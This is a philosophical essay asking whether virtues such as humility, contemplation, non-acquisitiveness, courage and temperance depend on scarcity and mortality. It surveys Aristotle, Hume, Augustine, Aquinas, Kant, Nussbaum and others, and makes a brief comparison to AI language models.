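# Do humility, contemplation and non-acquisitiveness depend on scarcity and mortality?

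## What does it mean for a virtue to depend on scarcity or mortality?

A virtue is an excellent trait of character, such as courage, honesty or generosity. Philosophers since ancient Greece and China have asked which traits are virtues and why people need them. One old answer is that virtues help creatures who face hunger, scarcity, injury and death to live well. If that is right, a being that never went hungry and never died might have no use for virtue, or might be unable to have it at all. This matters for three traits that religious and philosophical traditions have cultivated, which are humility, contemplation and non-acquisitiveness (not wanting or taking more than one has good reason to have). It also matters for AI systems, which do not hunger, age or die as animals do, and which some companies now try to train in good character.

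Suppose a village entrusts its grain to a storekeeper that needs no food, cannot fall ill and will never die. When the villagers praise its accounts, it replies that the farmers did the hard part. When they offer it a share of the harvest, it accepts only a little lamp oil to read the ledgers by. A human who behaved like this for thirty years would strike most people as humble and free of greed, but it is less clear that the storekeeper is either.

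The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright argues in *Virtue* (Gifford Archives), a chapter of his book *The Varieties of Goodness*, that to have a virtue is to have learned to keep some passion from clouding one's judgment of what is good or harmful. For courage the passion is fear, and for temperance it is the lust for pleasure. Someone who has never felt the pull of pleasure has had nothing to learn, so they may behave exactly as a temperate person does without being temperate. By the same reasoning, a storekeeper who has no use for grain shows no restraint in leaving it alone.

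The argument has a gap, though, because von Wright's condition concerns passions and the description of the storekeeper covers only needs. A being that cannot starve might still love praise, or want to fill rooms with things it will never use, as well-fed misers do. Whether the storekeeper has a virtue therefore depends on what passions it has, if any, and on what a virtue is.

### Virtue and the three traits

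The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised May 2026) defines a virtue as a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel, want, choose and act in characteristic ways, and for characteristic reasons. A trader who gives correct change only because he fears the inspector is not honest, even though an honest trader would give the same change. Because so much of a virtue lies in reasons and reactions, the entry warns against ascribing one based on a single act, or even a series of similar acts. Leaving grain untouched for thirty years would therefore not be enough to show that someone has a virtue.

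Aristotle observes in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by luck, or because somebody dictated it, without being a grammarian. Likewise, he argues, an act shows justice or temperance only if the agent knows what it is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm character, which he thought people acquire by practice.

Von Wright preferred to call virtues traits of character rather than dispositions, because in ordinary speech a disposition has one typical sign, the way sneezing is the sign of an allergy to horses. Courage has no such sign. Killing a tiger and jumping into cold water can both take courage, and killing a tiger does not prove that someone is brave. His objection applies more to a narrow notion of disposition than to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, which includes perception, feeling and reasons as well as acts.

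Humility is a right stance toward one's own limits, merits and standing, though accounts differ on which of these is central. A surgeon shows humility when she tells a patient that a colleague across town gets better results with this operation. Low self-esteem can produce the same referral, but a surgeon with low self-esteem also sends away patients she would have treated better than anyone, because she acts on a poor opinion of herself rather than the facts about who operates well. False modesty can also look like humility. Nicolas Bommarito, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018), holds that false modesty rules out every purely behavioural account of the trait, since people who are not modest can act as if they were.

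Contemplation is sustained attention to truth or reality for its own sake. A retired engineer contemplates when she goes back over an old proof, decades after any exam, to see why it holds. In *Whether Pleasure or Contemplation is the Highest Good*, a chapter of the *Ethics*, Aristotle argued that contemplation produces nothing beyond itself, whereas war and politics always aim at something further. He also linked contemplation with leisure, which can be confused with idleness. Idleness has no further purpose either, but it lacks the attention that contemplation requires. The German philosopher Josef Pieper, in *Leisure*, treated leisure as an attitude of mind that helps a person to perceive the world. Contemplation itself is an activity, and the trait is a lasting readiness to engage in it.

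Non-acquisitiveness is a settled disposition not to want or take more than one has good reason to have. For example, someone shows it by staying in the same flat after their salary doubles, because the flat still suits them. Aristotle remarks in the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that wealth is merely useful and that people want it for the sake of something else. If so, people have no reason to want more wealth than they can use. Poverty can look like non-acquisitiveness, but a man who owns only one coat because he cannot afford a second may still want ten.

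An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates circumstances from character. A very poor woman sees a stranger drop a full purse and gives it back. She deserves particular admiration if her poverty made this hard, but not if the difficulty came from a temptation to keep other people's money, which is a flaw in her character. On this view, fully virtuous people act well without inner struggle, so the storekeeper's lack of struggle does not by itself count against it. It differs from the woman because its circumstances never made honesty about the grain difficult, and perhaps its character never did either.

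### Five constraints

The phrase "scarcity and mortality" combines at least five facts about a being: it may die, the goods it wants may run short, it may be injured or fall ill, it may be ignorant or mistaken, and it may rely on others. Humans face all five together, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another.

Scarcity, mortality, bodily vulnerability, ignorance and dependence on others are easy to separate in thought. A person who never aged and who recovered from every wound would still get hungry, feel pain, forget things and need a doctor. A mortal with everything money can buy would still fall ill, make mistakes and die. A creature that died painlessly at a fixed hour, and was never injured or sick before then, would be mortal without being physically vulnerable, and it could still run out of books or time. Someone who knew everything worth knowing could still starve.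 A castaway can be hungry, hurt, ignorant and mortal while relying on nobody, although even a castaway once learned to speak and fish from other people. Aristotle separated the need for necessities from the need for other people. He thought that wise people and just people both need the necessities of life, but that once they have them, the just still need other people to treat justly, while the wise can contemplate alone, though perhaps better in company.

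A language model in public use has some human constraints but not others. Its trained weights do not wear out with age, and it has no body to injure. But it gives wrong answers, it depends on people to supply machines and electricity, and its maker can retire it. Retirement need not be much like death, since the maker can keep the weights and start the model again. For a trait such as admitting mistakes, the constraint that matters is ignorance, and there is much that a language model does not know.

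Some goods stay scarce however rich a society becomes. Only one runner can come first, so a world with unlimited bread would still offer occasions for vanity. An agent may also need a virtue because of a constraint on someone else. Von Wright observed that refusing a third helping at dinner may be temperate, because the eater risks indigestion, or considerate, because another guest might otherwise go without a second. The storekeeper cannot go hungry, but the villagers can, so what it does with the grain matters to them.

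### Four kinds of dependence

The word "depend" is as ambiguous as "scarcity". Suppose Marta grew up with three brothers and too little bread, and came to want no more than her fair share. Someone who says that this trait depends on shortage could mean any of four things.

| Kind of dependence | General claim | The claim about Marta's trait |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The constraint caused the trait to arise, in the species or in the person | She came to have it because bread ran short at home |
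| Occasion | The constraint supplies the situations in which the trait comes into play | Only a shortage gives her a chance to exercise it |
| Possession | No being without the constraint could have the trait | Nobody who was never exposed to shortage could have it |
| Value | The trait is worth having only because of the constraint | If bread never ran short, there would be no point in having it |

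Even if the origin claim is true, the trait may not depend on shortage in other ways. Marta may now live beside a bakery that gives its bread away at closing time and still take one loaf because one is all she needs, so she can exercise the trait without shortage. Her daughter, who has always lived in plenty, may have picked it up by watching her, so a person can have the trait without having experienced shortage. And the trait may be worth having because it leaves the mind free for other things, whether or not bread is short.

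The occasion claim implies just as little. Aristotle noted that a person can apparently possess virtue while asleep, or through a lifetime of inactivity. If so, endless bread would leave Marta's trait unused but intact. One could also admire the regard she shows for her brothers when bread is short, and think that regard good in anyone at any time. Aristotle did tie occasion to origin when he said that people become temperate by abstaining from pleasures and, once temperate, are best able to abstain. But that is a thesis about how humans learn. A trait that came from a parent's example, or from inheritance, could still have shortage as its only occasion.

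Suppose the possession claim is true because Marta had to be tempted by her brothers' bread to have the trait, and only a creature that can go short feels that temptation. Shortage would then be a condition of her having the trait, but its cause might still be her grandmother's example. She might exercise it mostly when shortage isn't involved, as with the free loaves, and its worth might lie in her peace of mind.

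The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gives the clearest illustration of the value claim in the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He argued that if strong liquor did no more damage than air or water, unlimited drinking would be no more blameable than breathing. The merit of sobriety therefore depends on having a body that drink can harm. A person in a world of harmless liquor could still be disposed to drink little, but the disposition would have no point. Bodily frailty also need not create the occasions for sobriety or be the origin of the trait. The occasions come when hosts pour drinks, and the trait may come from a strict upbringing.

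The traditional thesis therefore contains two claims that need separate arguments. One is a claim about value, sometimes mixed with a claim about occasion, that a being free of need would have no use for virtue. The other is that such a being could not have virtue at all, which is a claim about possession. Von Wright held a version of each, from different premises. He thought that having a virtue requires being susceptible to a passion, because virtue is the conquest of one. He also thought that virtues are valuable because they keep people from harm, not because they supply some further good, so conquering a passion where no harm threatens is only a "pseudo-virtue". A critic could accept either premise and reject the other. Evidence about how a trait arose, in evolution or in childhood, supports neither claim without a further premise.

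### Hume's doubt about the "monkish virtues"

If humility, contemplation and non-acquisitiveness are not virtues, it doesn't matter whether they depend on scarcity or mortality. Hume held that personal merit consists of mental qualities that are useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others. He thought the "monkish virtues" of celibacy, fasting, penance, mortification, self-denial, humility, silence and solitude were neither. In his view, they don't bring fortune, make anyone a more valuable member of society or better company, or add to a person's capacity for enjoyment. He thought they also dull the mind and sour the temper, so he classed them as vices. His list includes humility itself, self-denial, which is closely related to non-acquisitiveness, and silence and solitude, the conditions in which monks have tried to contemplate.

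Davie's *Hume on Monkish Virtues* (1999) argued that Hume's own formula does not support this verdict if applied without prejudice. Silence is useful to a student and agreeable to the neighbours, solitude helps a mathematician finish a proof, self-denial can help a household get through a bad winter, and a surgeon's humility is useful to her patients. Dallas Willard's *Hume's Remarks About "Monkish Virtues"* (2003) added that most items on the list are practices, and that only self-denial and humility are candidate virtues. Monks also prized many qualities that Hume himself counted as useful, including frugality, patience and industry. Whether the monkish traits pass Hume's test depends on facts about monastic life, which Willard complains Hume never looked into.

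Willard discusses a defence of Hume by James King, who took Hume's real target to be monkishness as a whole, a withdrawal from common life that suppresses natural desire and embraces suffering. This reading saves Hume's verdict by narrowing it. The verdict no longer applies to the surgeon who refers a patient, because the surgeon hasn't withdrawn from common life.

Philip Reed's *What's Wrong with Monkish Virtues?* (2012) raises another problem for the reply. In Reed's reading, Hume settles controversial cases by consensus, and usefulness counts only in so far as it influences what people approve of. Proving that solitude is useful would then not be enough; people would also have to come to approve of it. Humility has largely gained that approval, at least among philosophers, since Bommarito reports that most contemporary work treats it as a genuine virtue. Hume also thought better of related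 traits. Bommarito quotes him praising modesty, as a diffidence about one's own judgment that keeps the young open to instruction. *Secret Sentiments* finds in Hume a further virtue, decency, which requires no virtuous motive and consists only of "a fair outside". The storekeeper's polite response to praise could qualify as decency whatever the motive.

If the monkish traits do pass Hume's test, they do so for different reasons. Self-denial is useful mainly where something is short, and a household with a full barn gains little from it, so its value would depend on scarcity. The surgeon's humility is useful as long as surgeons can be mistaken or outdone, so its value depends on ignorance and differences in skill rather than on death. Contemplation can pass the other half of the test because it is agreeable to the person who engages in it. Aristotle thought the activity of philosophical wisdom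 was the most pleasant of all virtuous activities, and nothing in that pleasure obviously requires scarcity or death.

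## Would gods, angels or the blessed dead have virtues?

Aristotle ranked contemplation above the other virtuous activities partly because it was pleasant and partly because it was the only one he could imagine a god engaging in. He makes this second argument in a few lines near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and Christian theologians were still answering it sixteen centuries later.

### Aristotle's gods

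Aristotle starts from the belief, which he thinks everyone shares, that the gods are alive and happier than any other beings. He had already argued that happiness is an activity and not a mere disposition. He concludes that the gods must be doing something, and cannot lie asleep like Endymion, the youth in Greek myth who never woke up.

He then considers which virtues the gods could exercise. It would be absurd for them to make contracts and return deposits, so they do not perform acts of justice. He finds it just as hard to picture them taking risks because it is noble. Generous gods would need someone to give to, and it would be strange if they had money. Praising them for temperance would be tasteless, because they have no bad appetites. He expects the other virtues to be equally unsuited to gods, since the circumstances of human action are too trivial for them. A living being that neither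 acts nor makes anything can only contemplate, so he concludes that the gods contemplate and that the happiest human activity is the one most like theirs.

Aristotle's gods lack these virtues for different reasons. They have no use for courage because nothing in their situation threatens them, though a new enemy could change that. They have no use for temperance because they themselves have no bad appetites, so they would have nothing to restrain even if someone set a feast in front of them. The argument depends mostly on the absence of money, danger and bad appetites, and hardly at all on the absence of death. An immortal who coveted his neighbour's cattle, like several gods in Greek myth, would have endless opportunities for injustice.

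His own text also offers a possible answer to his question about whom the gods would give to. A little later he says that if the gods care about human affairs, as people suppose, it would be reasonable for them to reward those who love and honour reason, in which case they would be giving something to philosophers. The argument therefore works best for gods who have no dealings with humans. It does not fit the immortal storekeeper, whose whole job is to look after deposits of grain and return them. The villagers would not find that absurd, because they need the grain to eat.

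Aristotle also makes a stronger claim that does not depend on the gods' circumstances. He holds that the moral virtues are bound up with the passions, that some even seem to arise from the body, and that they therefore belong to our "composite nature". A pure intellect would then have no moral virtues, even in the middle of a war. This claim needs its own defence, because it assumes that firmness or fairness in a being without passions would not be courage or justice.

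### Cicero's islands

The Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero made a similar argument about human beings in the *Hortensius*, a lost dialogue in praise of philosophy. The passage survives because Augustine quoted it in *On the Trinity* in order to answer it. Cicero asks what people would need if they could live for ever in the islands of the blessed, the paradise of Greek legend. Eloquence would be useless there, because there would be no trials. So would the four virtues that later writers called cardinal: courage without toil or danger, justice without anyone else's goods to covet, temperance without lusts to govern, and prudence without a choice between good and evil. The islanders would be happy solely through learning about nature and understanding it. Cicero infers that people pursue knowledge by free choice and everything else from necessity.

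Living for ever would not by itself produce these results. A person who could not die might still covet a neighbour's house or drink too much, so Cicero has to add a claim about supply, that the islands contain nothing to covet, and a claim about character, that their inhabitants have no lusts. Aristotle, writing about the same legendary islands, assumed that abundance would not remove such desires. He thought that people who live in leisure and abundance have special need of temperance and justice, because good fortune tends to make people insolent. Two people who agree about what the islands provide could therefore still disagree about whether the islanders need temperance, because one thinks plenty satisfies desire and the other thinks it increases it.

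Cicero claims that the blessed dead would not need virtues such as bravery, not that they would lose them. Nor does his claim imply that virtue is valuable only as a tool. Marshall Bierson, in *And All Shall Be Changed*, points out that Bach's concertos would have little value if no rational creature could hear, yet listeners value them for their own sake. Virtue might likewise owe its value to human frailty and still be one of the things that make a life good.

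Bierson nonetheless thinks that Christians cannot accept Cicero's view. If virtue loses most of its value in the next life, people who expect to die soon have less reason to care about their characters, just as students would have less reason to study musical composition if everyone would be deaf within a year. Bierson finds this unacceptable. Cicero could reply that dying people have more occasions for courage than healthy people usually do, and that they can still cheat their heirs. But this gives them a reason to want a good character only for the time they have left.

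### Augustine's reply

Augustine agreed with much of this. He saw some merit in the view that prudence, courage and temperance end with this life. He conceded that nobody in heaven will help the wretched, guard against treachery, bear troubles patiently or control evil pleasures, since there will be no evil there, and he thought such acts would survive only as memories.

Augustine disagreed with Cicero most firmly about justice. Cicero had said that the blessed will be happy in knowing nature, and Augustine took the highest nature to be God, who created all the others. If accepting God's government is part of justice, then people who know God perfectly will always have occasion to be just. Accepting a superior's government also resembles humility, so Augustine's heaven appears to leave room for humility, which Cicero did not discuss.

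Augustine was more tentative about the other three cardinal virtues, and introduced his proposal with "perhaps". Prudence might be ranking no other good as high as God, with no risk of error. Courage might be holding fast to God with no hardship to endure, and temperance might be taking pleasure in nothing harmful, with no lust to resist.

A sceptic could say that Augustine uses the old names for different virtues. Holding fast to God when nothing tempts one to turn away has little in common with staying at one's post under attack. To answer this, Augustine would have to say what shared feature makes both courage.

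### Aquinas on what remains

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued in *Whether the moral virtues remain after this life*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, that these virtues remain in part. He divided a moral virtue into two elements. The material element is an inclination of the appetites toward certain passions and actions, to a certain degree. The formal element is the order that reason gives to those passions and actions. The material element ends with this life, because heaven contains no desire for food or sex, no fear of death, and no buying, selling or sharing out of goods. The formal element remains and becomes perfect, because the blessed reason rightly about everything in their new life and their appetites follow their reason completely. Aquinas could therefore agree with Aristotle about the gods with respect to the material element.

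Suppose Agnes enjoys wine but stops after two glasses because she has to walk her children home along a river. The material element of her temperance is her liking for wine, kept within limits. The formal element is that her desire follows her reasoned judgement of how much is worth having. In heaven there is no wine and no river, so the material element is gone. But her desires still follow her reason, and on Aquinas's account, which here follows Augustine, she delights in God.

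Her brother Tom rows a lifeboat. He is afraid of drowning, but he goes out in storms to help people in trouble. The material element of his courage is his fear and daring in the face of death. The formal element is that neither moves him away from what reason judges good. After death he can no longer drown and has nothing of that kind to fear, but he still holds steadfastly to what is good.

If this is right, however, it is hard to see why Agnes has temperance and Tom has courage. Both now have desires and feelings that follow reason in everything, which looks like one excellent quality rather than two. Aquinas considered similar objections in his *Disputed Question on the Cardinal Virtues*. One was that virtues are defined by their objects, so courage without mortal danger is no longer courage. Another was that a thing has not survived if only its general kind survives. Christians say that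 faith disappears in heaven, even though knowledge, the broader kind to which it belongs, remains.

Aquinas replied that a builder uses one art to lay a foundation, raise columns and finish a house, because each of these different operations leads to the next. Shipbuilding is a different art because it leads to something else. Likewise, a soldier's advance toward a battle, his firmness in it and his joy in the victory are different acts of the same courage. Aquinas compared heaven to the victory. He added that danger was never the goal of courage, only an obstacle to it, so courage becomes more perfect as the danger passes. Agnes and Tom would both rejoice in God, but the joy belonging to each virtue would be joy in him as the goal of that virtue's own acts, in the way that an army and a body of law both preserve civic peace by different means.

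The comparison is persuasive for Tom, who has been in the storms. It is less persuasive for someone who joins the victory parade without having been near the battle, because nothing connects that person's joy with standing firm.

It also led Aquinas to concede more to Cicero than the *Summa* article suggests. Earthly and heavenly acts belong to the same virtue only if the earthly acts are directed toward the heavenly ones. He thought this was true of the virtues God gives by grace, which he called infused. But the virtues people acquire by practice, which the ancient philosophers wrote about, are directed only toward life in a political community, and he agreed that these do not remain after death. So if Agnes learned temperance from her parents for purely worldly reasons, her temperance ends when she dies. On this account, a reader who does not believe in grace would have to accept Cicero's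 conclusion about all the virtues Cicero had in mind.

Aquinas thought that some virtues could not survive without their constraint, even with God's help. Faith is belief in a truth one cannot yet see, and hope is directed toward a good that is hard to attain and that one does not yet have. Both are defined by something missing, so neither can exist in people who see God and possess everything they hoped for. To tell whether another trait could outlast a given limit, one can ask whether the limit is part of the trait's definition or only part of the situations in which people usually exercise it.

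In the *Summa* article he also says that full temperance and courage require a body. Between death and the resurrection, only the roots of these virtues remain, in the reason and the will, because the soul without a body lacks the bodily appetites they perfect. Both virtues exist fully again once the soul regains a body, which can no longer die. So for Aquinas an immortal being can be fully temperate, but only if it has a body. Justice doesn't require one, because it belongs to the will.

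Aquinas spoke of God's courage, by which he meant that God does not change, and of God's temperance, by which he meant that the divine mind is turned toward itself. He held that these differ in kind from the human virtues and are not later stages of them. The third-century philosopher Plotinus denied that the divine Intellect has virtues at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plotinus* explains that he thought virtues exist only in souls, and that the Intellect is the pattern they copy. A citizen's courage governs emotion, while its pattern in the Intellect is "immateriality and abiding pure by itself". Both men describe a perfection that resembles courage, and they differ mainly over whether to call it courage.

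### A virtue that nobody uses

Even if the blessed keep their virtues, it is unclear what the virtues are for. Bierson argues that people who never meet danger can still be brave, provided they would do the right thing if danger came. He sees no reason why the Greek gods could not be brave in this sense, though the philosopher Martha Nussbaum denies that they could. But Bierson doubts that the gods would care whether they were brave. He is not troubled to hear that he lacks the physical abilities to hunt with a spear, and a god who will never be in danger might be equally untroubled by being called a coward.

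His own solution is that virtues are valuable chiefly because people need them to enjoy perfect conditions. He thinks no one could enjoy any pleasure for eternity without temperance. This reverses Cicero's reasoning, because it makes temperance matter most where pleasures never run out. It is also closer to Aristotle's worry about abundance than to his picture of the gods, because it assumes beings whose enjoyment can go wrong.

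T. Ryan Byerly (2017), in *Virtues of Repair in Paradise*, also raises the worry that a disposition might waste away if nobody ever exercised it. His main example is forgivingness, the disposition to forgive well. He argues that people who were wronged on earth would go on exercising it in paradise, although no one does wrong there. On his account, forgiveness at its best means giving up ill will and wanting some good to come to the offender through the offence. A woman could want this for the man who robbed her long after both had become incapable of robbery. If so, a past constraint can give occasions for a virtue for ever, and the acts need not all become mere memories, as Augustine supposed they would.

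### Kant's holy will

Augustine and Aquinas say that a good person who no longer has anything to struggle against has perfect virtue. Immanuel Kant thought this condition was better than virtue and needed a different name. In *Groundwork*, his 1785 book on the foundations of morality, he argued that the word "ought" makes sense only for a will that may fail to do what reason requires. A holy will, such as God's, is subject to the same moral law as a human will, but it agrees with that law by its own nature, so "ought" does not apply to it.

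For Kant, only a will that can be tempted can have virtue. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he defined virtue as fortitude against the inclinations within us that resist duty. He distinguished autonomy, in which reason gives itself the moral law, from autocracy, in which it also has the power to master inclinations that rebel. Virtue requires both. Finite holy beings, who cannot even be tempted, have no use for a doctrine of virtue. Having limits is therefore not enough for virtue. An angel might be less powerful than God and still lack virtue, because nothing tempts it. Anne Margaret Baxley, in *Virtue, self-mastery, and the autocracy of practical reason*, quotes a lecture in which Kant said that angels and God have holiness but not virtue.

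Kant thought virtue required the possibility of temptation, but not a constant fight against it. According to Baxley, he thought that a person who governs himself well enough to prevent any inner rebellion is better off than one who has to keep overcoming it. He also thought that virtue's real opponent is a tendency, deeper than hunger or lust, to put one's own happiness before the moral law. People can hold this tendency in check but never remove it. This is a corrective view of virtue, meaning that it treats virtues as countering faults or weaknesses common among humans. Von Wright's account was similar, except that he tied each virtue to a particular passion.

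Whether a being has any use for virtue depends on its needs, not on whether it will die. A person who lived for ever and still wanted things could be tempted for ever, and would have more use for virtue than a mortal saint. Kant held that inclination always shows the presence of a need, so a being with no needs would have no inclinations to master. But he used "need" broadly enough to cover any dependence of desire on sensation, so a well-fed immortal who enjoyed music would still count as needy.

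Kant and Aquinas disagree partly about words, since both rank effortless goodness above struggle, and partly about what humans can become. Kant thought that human morality at its highest is still only virtue, whereas Aquinas expected grace to carry people beyond temptation. The contemporary philosophers Pawl and Timpe describe how someone might reach that state without losing their freedom. They argue that the redeemed cannot choose to sin because they see no good reason to, and that this inability comes from a character they freely formed. The redeemed would then be as unable to do wrong as Kant's holy beings, but their goodness would come from choices they made when they could have chosen badly, rather than from their nature.

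Freedom from temptation is not enough for holiness either, since a stone is never tempted. Kant's holy will acts because it grasps what is good, so a storekeeper that left the grain alone out of indifference would be neither virtuous nor holy.

### Which kind of dependence?

These five authors tie moral virtue to danger, need, temptation or the body, and none of them makes death by itself a condition of having a moral virtue. They disagree about whether these constraints create occasions to exercise a virtue, make it valuable or make it possible to have.

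| Author | Dependence asserted | Dependence denied |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Occasion: the gods have no contracts, dangers or gifts to deal with. Possession: moral virtue requires a nature with a body and passions. | Possession, for contemplation, which the gods have more fully than humans |
| Cicero | Value: people need the four cardinal virtues only where there is toil, danger, coveting or lust. | Value, for the knowledge of nature |
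| Augustine | Occasion: acts such as helping the wretched end with this life. | Possession, firmly for justice and tentatively for the other three |
| Aquinas | Occasion, for all earthly acts. Possession, for faith, hope and the virtues people acquire for civic life. | Possession, for cardinal virtues given by grace, though temperance and courage need a body to exist fully |
| Kant | Possession: only a being that could be tempted can have virtue. | Value, for a good will, which is at least as good without temptation |

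## Is mortality part of what courage, justice and moderation are?

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further than any of these five authors by making death part of what the moral virtues are. In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), a book about the Greek and Roman philosophers who came after Aristotle, she argued that the structure of human virtue is inseparable from human limits, above all mortality. The argument appears in a chapter on the Roman poet Lucretius, who tried to cure his readers of the fear of death. Nussbaum offered her own consolation, which is that people have less reason to want endless life if it would destroy the value of love, friendship and justice. She defended the same conclusion in her essay "Transcending Humanity", which starts from Odysseus's refusal to stay with the goddess Calypso and become immortal.

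### Homer's gods

Nussbaum's test case is the gods of Greek myth, who resemble humans in their bodies, passions and quarrels but cannot die. She takes courage to be "a certain way of acting and reacting in the face of death". The gods never face death, so they can have at most a "pale simulacrum" of courage in their attitude to pain. In the *Iliad*, for example, the warrior Diomedes wounds Aphrodite in the hand, and she drops the son she was rescuing and runs to her mother, who heals her. On Nussbaum's view, if Aphrodite had stood her ground, she would have shown something that only resembled courage.

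In her account, moderation is how beings manage their appetites when excess can make them ill and eventually kill them. Gods do not face this risk, even if they feast every night.

Nussbaum argues that people take justice seriously because political justice and private generosity deal with goods, such as food, that people need to stay alive. If nobody needed these goods to survive, she thinks, their distribution would not matter in the same way or to the same extent, and justice would become optional or pointless. Similarly, she thinks that if children could survive without parents, and citizens without a city, human relationships would become more like the playful, optional ones among Homer's gods.

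Nussbaum's argument about justice describes a community in which everyone is immortal. An immortal storekeeper who divides grain among mortal villagers is in a different position, because the division decides which of them eat. On her premises, justice is serious because somebody needs the goods, even if the person handing them out does not.

John Martin Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, replied that beings who cannot die could still risk horrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from the people they love. He thinks that facing those risks well would be courage or something very like it. Parents would still have to protect their children from physical and psychological damage. Whether goods were distributed fairly might still affect who had a decent standard of living, even if no one could starve to death. Fischer does not think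 the matter is settled, but doubts that immortals' values would be unrecognisable to us.

He adds that suffering which can go on indefinitely may be all the more worth avoiding. This reverses Nussbaum's argument, because some risks are greater when death cannot end the suffering. Tithonus, who in another Greek myth receives endless life without endless youth, has more to fear from old age than any mortal. Aphrodite has little to fear from Diomedes because her wounds heal quickly, but a goddess whose wounds never healed would need courage to go near him.

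Nussbaum's argument also applies to fewer beings than the word "immortal" suggests. Anderson (2014), in *Death and Value Reignition*, a master's thesis in philosophy, points out that people have nearly always used the word for beings who do not age but can still die, as the gods Osiris, Adonis and Quetzalcoatl do. Anderson would reserve it for beings that cannot die at all. On that usage, even a human mind running as software is mortal, because someone could destroy the computer. An ageless soldier who can be shot still risks death, and perhaps has more future to lose than other soldiers, so he can be courageous even by Nussbaum's strict definition.

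### Nussbaum's earlier and later views

The strict definition is narrower than what Nussbaum wrote earlier. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her claim in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) that there is no courage "without the risk of death or of serious damage". Fischer's immortals meet that condition because they risk serious damage.

Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, also explained how she thought Aristotle picked out the virtues. He began with a part of life in which nearly everyone has to make choices, then used the name of a virtue for whatever it is to choose well there. Managing bodily appetites has a virtue because people have to do it and often do it badly, but listening to attractive sounds has none because it seldom causes trouble. Nussbaum lists eleven such parts of life, including property, anger, telling the truth and joking in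 company. She mentions death only under courage, where she describes the relevant part of life as fear of important damages, "esp. death". By this method a deathless being would have fewer occasions for courage, but it would still have to decide whether to tell the truth.

She nevertheless went further in the same paper, writing that mortality is an essential feature of human circumstances, and that an immortal's values and virtues would be so different that it makes no sense to see the immortal as taking part in the same search for the good. Her list does not support so sharp a break, since most of what is on it could remain if people no longer died.

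Nussbaum has since changed her mind about part of this. According to *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection to which she contributed, she came to think that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. In *Chicago's Best Ideas*, the announcement of a public lecture on very long lives, she later called the argument of "Younger Martha" (herself in 1994) flawed and said that Lucretius had a better argument against living indefinitely. She may have meant his argument from population, which she had already discussed in 1994. He argued that if people kept being born and nobody died, the world would become too crowded to live in. This is an objection to everyone living forever, and it implies nothing about whether an immortal could be brave.

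She has therefore withdrawn the consolation. Someone could do that and still hold that courage requires mortality, if they accepted that immortals would lack courage but thought endless life worth that loss. But her 1994 case for the value of mortality no longer supports the claim that death is part of what courage is, and Fischer's examples count directly against that claim.

### Courage without danger

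Fischer's reply works for immortals who can be hurt, but not for a being that is perfectly safe. Bierson's view can cover such a being because it treats courage as a disposition, which a human or a god can have without ever meeting danger. For a god, having this disposition means that he would have risked his life had he been mortal. If Bierson is right, mortality may supply the occasions for courage, but a being can have courage without being mortal.

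The reply works better for the human than for the god. We can judge whether a librarian would be brave in a fire by imagining her, as she is, in a burning library. To judge whether Apollo would be brave in the face of death, we have to imagine him with a different nature, and it is hard to know which of his attitudes would survive the change. He might become terrified on learning that his life could end, although nothing in his present character resembles cowardice. There may be no answer to what a being that is safe by nature would do in danger, though there usually is one for a being that is safe by luck or good management.

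Bierson mentions a way to rescue Nussbaum's conclusion. If people become courageous only by doing courageous things, then gods who never have the chance to do them can never become courageous. But this argument would not show that the blessed dead lack courage, since they could have acquired it on earth. It also replaces a claim about what courage is with a claim about how it arises, so it would not apply to a being that got its dispositions in some other way.

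Bierson uses examples of generosity to show why Nussbaum's general idea is attractive. In the Gospel of Luke, a poor widow puts two small coins into the temple treasury, and Jesus says that she has given more than all the rich. Similarly, Bierson says, someone who gives away ten dollars is more generous if that is all she has than if she has a thousand, and a millionaire who gives half a million is more generous than a billionaire who gives the same. He then imagines an "infinitillionaire", whose wealth is unlimited. This person would have just as much left after any gift, so no gift could be a sacrifice. Bierson concludes that such a person could never be financially generous.

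These examples involve a limit on money, not on life. An immortal with ten dollars could give it all away, as the widow gave her coins, and a dying infinitillionaire still could not make a financial sacrifice. Bierson notes that the resurrected, as Christians imagine them, would not be endlessly wealthy.

It is also doubtful that the infinitillionaire lacks generosity. By Bierson's own test for courage, applied to generosity, she is generous if she would have given her last coins had she been poor. Even now she can do much of what generous people do, such as noticing that a neighbour needs a new roof, caring whether he gets it, and giving him the money without humiliating him. The comparison with the widow shows that sacrifice makes a gift more admirable, and perhaps better evidence of the giver's character, but it does not show that a giver who cannot make sacrifices has no generosity.

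### What makes virtues worth having

Even if a safe being can be brave, it may have no use for bravery. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave two accounts of why virtues are worth having, with different implications for beings unlike us.

In her 1978 essay "Virtues and Vices", Foot held the corrective view, as Kant and von Wright had before her. She argued that each virtue either resists a temptation or makes up for a lack of motivation. In her view, people need courage and temperance only because fear and the desire for pleasure often lead them to act badly. Justice and charity make up for a lack of motivation, since most people care less about other people's rights and welfare than about their own. Foot thought that if everyone were as attached to the good of others as to their own, we would no more need a virtue of benevolence than we now need a virtue of self-love.

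On the corrective view, the virtues a being needs depend on how it is liable to go wrong. An immortal who dreaded ridicule would need something like courage, but a mortal species that felt fear only when it should run away would not. Some beings might need virtues that humans have no name for. For instance, a creature that never got tired or bored might need to know when to stop.

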